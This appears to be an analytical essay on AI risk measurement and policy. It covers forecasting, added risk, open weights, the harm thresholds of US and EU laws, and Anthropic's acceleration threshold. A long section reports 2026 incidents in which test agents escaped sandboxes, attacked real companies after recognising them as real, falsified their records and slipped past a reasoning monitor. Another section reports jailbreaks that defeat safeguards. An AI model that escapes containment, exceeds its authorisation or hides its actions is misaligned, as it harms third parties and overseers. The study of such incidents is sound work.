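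Small improvements in the reliability of basic systems could matter a great deal. In a simple model, a society depends on five systems, such as electricity and finance, and collapses if at least three fail in the same decade. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of collapse is about 0.86%. Halving each chance to 5% lowers it to about 0.12%, a reduction of 0.74 percentage points. If a fair share of such collapses would be permanent, ordinary reliability work would then be among the best ways to reduce existential risk. Real failures also spread between systems, which makes collapse more likely but its probability much harder to calculate.

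The weak point is whether a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread quickly, but the world recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

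Kasirzadeh does not claim that every social harm threatens civilisation. She wants central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. If she is right, an alignment researcher and someone who works on surveillance or job losses may both be reducing the probability of an existential catastrophe.

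### A probability without feedback

Nobody can observe the probability of catastrophe that a project is supposed to reduce. Suppose an observer thinks a project is equally likely to have cut the chance of catastrophe this century from 10% to 9% or to have done nothing. If humanity survives the century, the observer should be only 50.3% confident that the project worked, because survival was 91% likely if it worked and 90% likely if it did not. If everyone dies, there will be no observer. A randomised trial able to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards would need more than 13,000 Earths with the project and as many without it.

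Estimates made in advance depend partly on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause. When they answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. In a follow-up, respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. If that figure were right, no project could reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points, because the entire risk would be about 1,500 times smaller. An institute employee, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected a smaller effect among experts and practised forecasters, who are more used to such questions. Experts' estimates still differ widely, for reasons beyond wording.

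Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: the frequency of similar past events, an accepted theory or their own judgement. Insurers can use past car accidents and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. But AI has never caused an extinction and no accepted theory gives the probability that it will, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions on people who do not share the forecaster's judgement, though they accept their use in research and private decisions.

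Estimates of what a project achieves are even less certain. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* calculates that the average researcher saves 830 years of human life under one set of assumptions and five million under another. Mistakes can also go unnoticed. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) attributed a 0.75% estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe to a forecasting group whose estimate was 25%, and a member of the group spotted the error about six weeks later. A firm that made the same 33-fold underestimate of its email breaches would soon find out from its losses. McLean likewise reports that much AI safety research lacks the feedback loops of ordinary science.

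### Proxies, warning signs and unmeasured dangers

One response is to count intermediate results, such as useful research papers or contacts with policymakers, as NunoSempere recommends. NunoSempere also suggests comparing people who narrowly won a place on a research fellowship with those who narrowly missed one. This would show whether the fellowship helped the fellows' careers, but not whether those careers reduced existential risk. A funder would also still have to decide how many papers are worth one law. These measures can even improve while the risk grows, because useful safety research may also help developers build more powerful AI sooner.

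Warning signs are more promising. In her interview with McLean, Ajeya Cotra hoped that tests on earlier models would show a trend towards danger, so that developers would not have to discover that a future GPT-7 was dangerous by testing it directly. They would already have written down what to do when the trend reached a certain point. According to a summary of *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thinks that gradual progress would let people see the threat in existing systems without having to extrapolate. This would give alignment researchers some of the feedback they lack and give experiments on current models a clear purpose.

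Relying on warning signs works only if danger grows slowly enough to notice and tests reveal it. Four of McLean's experts thought a very rapid transition was likely once AI could do AI research, and one thought it was unlikely. Hubinger doubted that tests of a model's behaviour could reliably rule out deception, and wanted researchers to understand its internal workings as well. The absence of warning signs is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a clear warning sign is of danger.

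Bostrom also argues that a risk can be large even if nobody can measure it. A traveller who cannot tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion has reason to stay out. Even a confident estimate that the risk is low may not be very reassuring. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million but has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, in which case the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the possible error.

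The lion analogy is a good answer to anyone who treats an unmeasured risk as zero. Many of McLean's experts similarly found the probability question unhelpful, since what mattered to them was that the risk was not zero. But a funder choosing between two proposals needs to know which one lowers the risk more, and the analogy doesn't help with that. The traveller also loses little by avoiding the cave, whereas people who gave up superintelligence might lose the much longer lives it could bring. The right amount of caution therefore still depends on the probability that nobody can measure.

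## Acceptable risk, added risk and harm thresholds in policy

A regulator has to decide whether a company may sell a product, and what the company must do first, before researchers agree on the probability of a catastrophe. Policymakers therefore ask narrower questions: whether the remaining risk is tolerable given the benefits, how much of that risk the system adds to what people could already do, and whether the system has crossed a threshold that triggers a legal duty. The same model can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

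### Tolerable risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51 leaves the level of tolerable risk to society, and regulators in older industries have set numbers for it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 as the limit for workers and about 1 in 10,000 as the limit for the public. Below about 1 in a million, it usually requires no further action. Between these levels, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

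Suppose a chatbot advises 10 million patients a year and its mistakes kill 100 of them, a risk of 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that society will spend up to $10 million to prevent one death. Using a second model to check the answers would prevent 60 deaths for $90 million, well below the $600 million limit for that many deaths. Having nurses read every answer as well would prevent 30 of the remaining 40 deaths but cost $5 billion, over 16 times the $300 million limit. A regulator using this limit would require the second model but not the nurses. The residual risk would be 40 deaths a year, which people may accept if the chatbot also catches illnesses that doctors miss.

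The calculation depends on counting deaths, which nobody can do for catastrophes. Governments have mostly let developers decide what level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. Singhal objects that Meta promises to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" but judges for itself what is acceptable. The objection is fair, though legislatures have not given Meta a number to use instead. Under Guide 51, designers should anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a developer who follows it can't dismiss jailbreaks as the users' fault.

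### Added risk and its baseline

Added risk is a difference between two worlds:

added risk = expected harm with the system − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's probability times its size. Suppose fraudsters in one country steal $500 million a year using emails they write by hand or with older models. A company releases a better model, and half the fraudsters switch to it. The next year they steal $501 million, $250 million of it using emails written with the new model. If nothing else has changed, the new model was used in $250 million of fraud but added only $1 million. Withdrawing it would save victims only that $1 million, because the fraudsters would go back to their old tools.

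By contrast, a model can add to expected deaths even when the harm remains very unlikely. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, it adds 20 expected deaths a year.

How much risk a model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. *deepseek v4 thinks different*, a post on a small evaluation blog, describes a test of how well DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with openly released weights, could break into computer systems. The model did far better than its predecessor, which had made no material progress on the test. It did not materially improve on what other open models could already do, but combining it with one of them, GLM 5.1, did. An official could therefore report a large added risk, none or some, depending on which comparison they used.

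A baseline that moves with the technology also hides gradual change. If each of 20 releases raises expected harm by 4% over the previous one, no single release adds much, but by the twentieth the expected harm is 2.2 times its original level. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in 2022, would reveal the increase, but an official still couldn't determine from that comparison whether blocking the twenty-first release would reduce harm.

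The added risks of separate products also do not sum to the risk of all of them together. Suppose attackers could use either of two models to do the same $100 million of harm. Withdrawing only one would prevent none of the harm, so each company can truthfully report an added risk of zero, yet withdrawing both would prevent all of it. FAR.AI's test of four closed models suggests that this is a practical problem. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The makers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each argue that attackers would simply use the other's model. For any attack that all four models can assist, stronger safeguards on Fable 5 would do little to protect the public until both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro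 improve.

### The dispute over open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, modify it and remove its safeguards. In 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that the risks of releasing some future models' weights could outweigh the benefits, partly because nobody can take the weights back. They judged releases by what capable models might enable later.

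Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues used added risk instead in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked researchers to name a specific threat and establish how much of it existed without open models and how well existing defences coped. Researchers would then show how much risk open models added and estimate how easily society could defend against it. Most studies of misuse had skipped the comparison with existing risk. Some, for instance, showed that a model would give out dangerous biological information but didn't check whether a web search would do the same. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

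Early evidence on weapons supported the case against restricting open models. In a RAND experiment published in January 2024, teams planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot, and the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were. That July, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor open models rather than restrict them, because the evidence of added risk did not yet justify restrictions.

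Those findings applied to the models of the time. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a trial in which people using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on a weapons-planning task as people with only the internet. Claude is a closed model, but the result showed that a model could add a good deal to web search, and open models have continued to approach closed ones in ability.

A developer can train an open model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that users could easily remove such guardrails from the open model DeepSeek-R1. The same was true of several closed models whose makers let customers retrain them, including GPT-4o, so keeping a model's weights closed does not guarantee that its guardrails stay in place.

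*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under attack, its safeguards failed between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain. The three attacks took roughly 15 minutes to two and a half hours of human time and required no special expertise. One was a publicly shared jailbreak for the model's predecessor, and it worked unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

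This is strong evidence that the safeguards do little to stop anyone who wants to get past them. It doesn't measure added risk, because the testers did not compare the answers with what an attacker could get elsewhere. But the test does simplify that comparison, because it shows that an attacker can use nearly everything the model can do. An official can therefore ignore the refusals and compare the model's underlying abilities with those of the alternatives. The break-in test of the same model is one attempt at this comparison, for one kind of harm.

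Struppek and colleagues emphasise that nobody can patch the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. How much this matters depends on how long the added harm would last. Suppose a model adds $10 million of harm a month. A company that runs it on its own servers and withdraws it after one month limits the harm to $10 million. If the weights are public and defences take three years to catch up, the total is $360 million. Because irreversibility multiplies the added harm, it makes no difference if the model adds none. If equally capable open models would have appeared within six months anyway, only those six months count. But the ability to patch a model helps only if its developer uses it. Struppek and colleagues attacked V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have blocked a jailbreak that was already public.

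There is less evidence of actual misuse than of what models can be made to do in tests, and it is biased toward models that run on their developers' servers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic could see the activity on its own servers, and it banned the accounts. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, no developer would have had any records to examine. The shortage of similar reports about open models is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

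Added risk seems to be the right quantity for deciding whether to release a model, provided the estimate covers the whole life of the release. An estimate made on release day can turn out too low if people combine the weights with better tools, or too high if newer models make the weights irrelevant. Kapoor and colleagues list the inability to withdraw access among the distinctive features of open models, so their method can account for it. The calculation should also include the benefits of release. Researchers can inspect an open model, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company.

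### Harm thresholds in three laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act that June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. The European Union's AI Act dates from 2024. All three laws single out the most powerful models partly by the amount of computing used to train them. California's threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU presumes that a model is powerful enough above 10²⁵. This number is a practical trigger because a developer can work it out before training begins, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the model could do, which each law addresses with a separate definition.

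| Law | What it defines | Minimum harm | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control |
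| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Critical harm | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | A weapon of the same kinds; conduct by a model without meaningful human intervention that would be a serious crime if a person did it |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No number; a significant impact on the EU market | The reach of the most capable general-purpose models, or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, where these can spread at scale |

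California's definition leaves out harm that accumulates. If bad medical advice from a chatbot killed 10,000 people a year, one at a time, no single incident would come near the threshold. Discrimination, loss of privacy and unemployment don't count at any scale. The definition also appears to leave out large accidents caused by a model that stays under human control. If an AI system managing a power grid made a mistake and the blackout killed 200 people, the system would not have helped anyone build a weapon, committed a crime or evaded anyone's control. Machine-learning safety researchers originally set out to prevent this kind of failure. The condition about human oversight might also exclude a billion-dollar cyberattack if criminals closely supervised the model throughout.

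The New York bill left out much the same things. It set a higher minimum for casualties and had no separate category for a model that evades control, so an escape would have counted only if it led to one of the listed harms. It was stricter in one respect, because it included a test of acceptable risk that prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it does not prohibit them from releasing a model whose risk is too high.

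The EU's definition is much wider and can include damage to fundamental rights or to society that kills nobody. Its main limit is that the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so it excludes harm that a small, specialised model could equally cause. Other parts of the Act regulate AI in areas such as hiring and credit, but the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the definition sets no numerical threshold, a company and a regulator can agree on every fact about a model and still dispute whether its impact is "significant".

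It can even be unclear what counts as one incident, since one flaw can affect every copy of a model. If a hijacked agent did $200,000 of damage at each of 10,000 firms, the total would be $2 billion. California's threshold would apply if this counted as one incident but not if it counted as 10,000. People who work on resilience would worry about the total either way.

SB 53 also contains a version of added risk. A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that people can already find, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots). A developer can therefore defend a dangerous answer by showing that a textbook contains similar information, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot provides it, so the baseline does not rise with every model release. Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks,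 by contrast, compares an output with what other available models can do.

None of the definitions states how probable the harm has to be. California's law sets an exact casualty threshold for a catastrophe but requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Developers must judge what probability meets that standard, which could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

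California's law also covers risks from models that a developer uses only internally. But none of the three laws sets a threshold for how much AI may speed up the development of better AI, while Anthropic's own safety policy does. People worry about this acceleration because safety work and outside oversight might not keep up.

The threshold has changed several times. In March 2025, Anthropic split an earlier version into two levels, one for a model that could fully automate entry-level research and one for a dramatic acceleration in progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, contains the current one. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains the two ways to meet it. A model could be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company says is not close.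 Or progress could double:

acceleration = progress per year now ÷ progress per year at baseline ≥ 2

The company can meet the threshold if it either observes or expects a doubling of the pace relative to what it would be without significant help from AI. It also has to compare the present pace with the fastest it had sustained without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend, if it continues, must be likely to bring still greater acceleration.

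In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The nonprofit evaluator METR read the unredacted version and gave its assessment in early November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of 15 July, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that they had not. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two, although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two"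 would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about the wording "less than two", which gave readers a confidence that the data did not support, because a difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. The review also separates the question of whether a company has crossed the threshold from the question of how much risk remains. The threshold is an early warning, and a company can cross it while the residual risk is still low.

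METR had also found problems with the company's previous report, from February, which relied largely on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objects that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

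METR then estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that the team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and that other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9 on one composite of benchmark scores. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase by October to AI. In its opening summary, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted METR's restriction to well-specified tasks.

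The same acceleration looks much larger when measured by researchers' work. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how this could fit with a doubling of total progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Suppose half of all progress comes from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If finding better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, labour must increase by three squared, or nine times. Cotra's range is four to nine, and she raises it to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner. She concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

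Four days later, in an amended share prospectus of 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, stated that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading.

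### Expected and observed progress

A company that waits to observe faster progress before acting will act late. Suppose its pace of progress doubles on 1 January and it needs six months of results to be sure of the change. By July it has made as much progress as it used to make in a year, and the models it was worried about are already in use. On 2 November, Anthropic added to its prospectus that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred. Observation may also be getting less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

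Expectations are much harder for outsiders to check than past progress. METR could examine the data on past progress, although its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers accelerate. The redactions included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the November decision depends on. Zinner adds that the filing does not identify the models, the size of the expected acceleration or its date. If the forecast is wrong, nobody outside the company will be able to tell which part failed.

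Anthropic also had financial reasons both for and against reporting that it had met the threshold. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it offers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $60 billion. News that research is accelerating may attract investors, while news that it has become harder to control may put them off. If a company can meet a threshold just by expecting to meet it, the company has some choice over the timing.

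Whether an unverified forecast is good enough depends on what the threshold triggers. If precautions would prevent the loss caused by delay, they are worth taking once the probability that they are needed exceeds their cost divided by that loss. If they cost $50 million and delay would cost $1 billion, that probability is 5%, and waiting for proof would be a mistake. Anthropic's planned measures at this threshold are among the cheaper ones. According to Zinner, they include keeping records of critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and testing alignment more systematically. The policy reserves its more demanding measures for the industry as a whole, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Acting on a forecast seems right for measures like those Anthropic plans, even if the forecast later proves wrong. A government-ordered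 pause would cost far more, and the government would need evidence that people outside the company could examine.

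## The 2026 incidents in which models attacked real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. Nobody had told the models to attack those organisations. The disclosures gave outsiders more evidence than usual, and security specialists, alignment researchers and legislators drew different lessons from largely the same reports.

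In a typical test, a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve secret text called the flag. Developers want to know what the model can do at its most dangerous, so they switch off safeguards that would block hacking in the released product. This is safe only if the model can't reach anyone else's machines.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest attack came from OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a set of 898 hacking tasks called ExploitGym, which the company ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access, and it had tested the sandbox and thought it was sound. But the agents could reach one shared service that supplied software packages, and they used previously unknown flaws in it to get onto the internet.

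Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days they spent at OpenAI examining the agents' records. About 1,200 agents had turned the package service into a message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Many had impossible tasks, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags. But they thought the automated scorer would also check how they got the flags, so they looked for information about the scorer. The scorer did not check this, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

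The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories. They also took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI had missed several warnings. A team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to the test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI closed the holes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

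### Open connections at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases among 141,006 test runs. The test machines belonged to Irregular, the testing company whose staff co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed had left the machines online. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

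Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, including a scanner at a security company, and Mythos 5 used the credentials it obtained there to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

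Meta also blamed a misconfiguration at Irregular. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 altered the internal environment of the company it breached. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test but reportedly took no information.

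| Developer | Attack | Developer found out | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | September |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August |
| Google | May | End of July | September |

### Anthropic's change of verdict

In July, Anthropic called its three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, and Anthropic concluded that Claude believed this. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that verdict and judged the conduct misaligned. It regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

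The new verdict rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through the original run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the preceding run, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It calls the other fault recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

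The three models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its earlier decision to stop, which had been the most reassuring part of the July report, may have been chance.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four cases. It was judging its own product, although it had agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. The finding also doesn't cover other companies' models, or a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5. OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify their records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsified passages, in which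 an agent had run a different command from the one shown.

### Why the test machines were online

Many security specialists think the open connection matters more than what Claude believed. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats the Hugging Face attack mainly as a containment failure and sees the same lessons in Anthropic's cases. He thinks security fundamentals from three decades ago still determine the outcome. Anthropic concedes much of this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, instead of assuming that some barrier would fail.

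The choice of measure matters a lot here. The July cases involved six runs out of 141,006, a failure rate of about 0.004%, which a machine-learning researcher might consider excellent. A security engineer would point out that one of the six put malicious code on 15 strangers' systems. The percentage is also doubtful, because the denominator includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The rate among runs that were actually online may have been far higher.

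Even the number of incidents is disputed. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reports Irregular's argument that the public disclosures did not describe materially separate incidents, because the activity came from a single test scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that a shared cause does not make several events one incident. Counting faults and victims separately could settle most of this dispute. But part of the disagreement is factual, because Anthropic's cases involved three different scenarios and Irregular's description can't cover them all.

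### Who was told, and when

Policymakers have mostly asked who was told about the attacks, when they were told, and who was responsible. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Meta's chief executive two days after the company disclosed the attack. She asked when Meta had detected it, when it had told the victim, whether it had told any federal agency, and who had approved testing with reduced safeguards. She also called for federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure.

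The companies handled notification differently. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations described in its first report three days after finding the cases, though it could reach only two of the organisations at first. Neither of those two had noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face made the attack on its systems public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected its models to it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. Google learned of its case at the end of July and thought the case did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed the attacks in September, after a newspaper had reported them.

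Existing and proposed rules would have covered few of these incidents. None is known to have come near California's threshold for a catastrophe. Two members of Congress cited the Hugging Face attack when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill requires reports only of events outside structured testing, so it would not have covered the attack. The bill's draft predates the disclosure of the attack, which may explain the gap.

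Legal liability is still unclear. The Record notes that the attacks could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws, but neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had notified regulators. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a good approach for engineers trying to prevent a repeat, but it does not establish who is legally liable to the victims.

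### Safety against cybersecurity

By October, TIME magazine had covered the argument. *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) describes two communities clashing over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, gives her personal view that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, the computer scientist and security expert James Mickens describes cynics among security researchers who are more suspicious of the companies than of the models. They think sandbox escapes had happened before, and that companies publicise them now to prepare for a claim to have built AGI. Mickens does not choose between the two views.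 He wants stronger sandboxes and also thinks the incidents show that even leading developers cannot guarantee alignment.

To apply the test for a dispute about measures, both sides can drop the phrases "containment failure" and "alignment failure" and state what each attack needed. It needed a path to a real system and a model that would attack what it found there:

expected attacks = N · c · a

N is the number of test runs, c is the share with a path to real systems, and a is the share of those in which the model attacks one. If either c or a had been zero, there would have been no attacks. So McKerchar can correctly say that proper isolation would have prevented Anthropic's cases, and an alignment researcher can correctly say that better conduct by the model would have prevented them too. Anthropic accepts both claims. This part of the dispute ends once both sides acknowledge that both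 failures occurred.

They can still disagree about which failure is more likely to lead to something worse. Suppose a company makes 100,000 test runs and one in 1,000 is accidentally connected to the internet. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. At those rates, the company should expect 80 attacks from Mythos 5 or 30 from a newer model. A second, independent barrier that fails once in 100 runs would reduce Mythos 5's 80 attacks to 0.8. With these invented numbers, adding a barrier reduces attacks far more than the improvement in the models' conduct does, which supports the security side.

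But the calculation assumes that c does not depend on the model. That was true at Irregular, where somebody had left the connection open, but not at OpenAI, where the agents created their own way out and told others how to follow. More capable models may find more such paths, and barriers that share a flaw do not fail independently. How well monitoring works can also depend on the model's conduct. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach. Anthropic found that a similar monitor, run after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

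The UK institute's testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, so an accidental connection can't explain what it did. The institute said it found no resulting harm.

McKerchar's explanation therefore seems right for the cases at Irregular but incomplete for OpenAI's. Conduct will not necessarily get worse as models improve, since Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models. Both companies also found that agents with impossible tasks look for another way to finish, a cause that fits neither camp's usual account. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the attack were among the 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Checking that a test has a solution may be one of the easiest precautions.

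People who share a forecast can still disagree about who should decide what is safe enough. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation but said no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. He wants every defender to have broad access to AI. Lovely argues in *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know* that the public should have a say in whether companies build machines that can replace human labour. Mickens asks who gets to define alignment, and whether it should be companies or governments. For now, the companies mostly decide. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed outside hacking tests under its own rules, while OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run.

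## How much disagreement comes from definitions

In the dispute over the summer's attacks, part of the disagreement ended once both sides stated what each attack had needed, but their forecasts of worse attacks still differed. A handful of such cases can't show how often disagreements about AI risk come from different definitions of success. Three studies give broader evidence, although none was designed to measure this. One analyses podcast interviews, another had forecasters argue about extinction for eight weeks, and the third is a survey of AI experts. They suggest that disagreements about extinction come mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect.

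### Five kinds of disagreement

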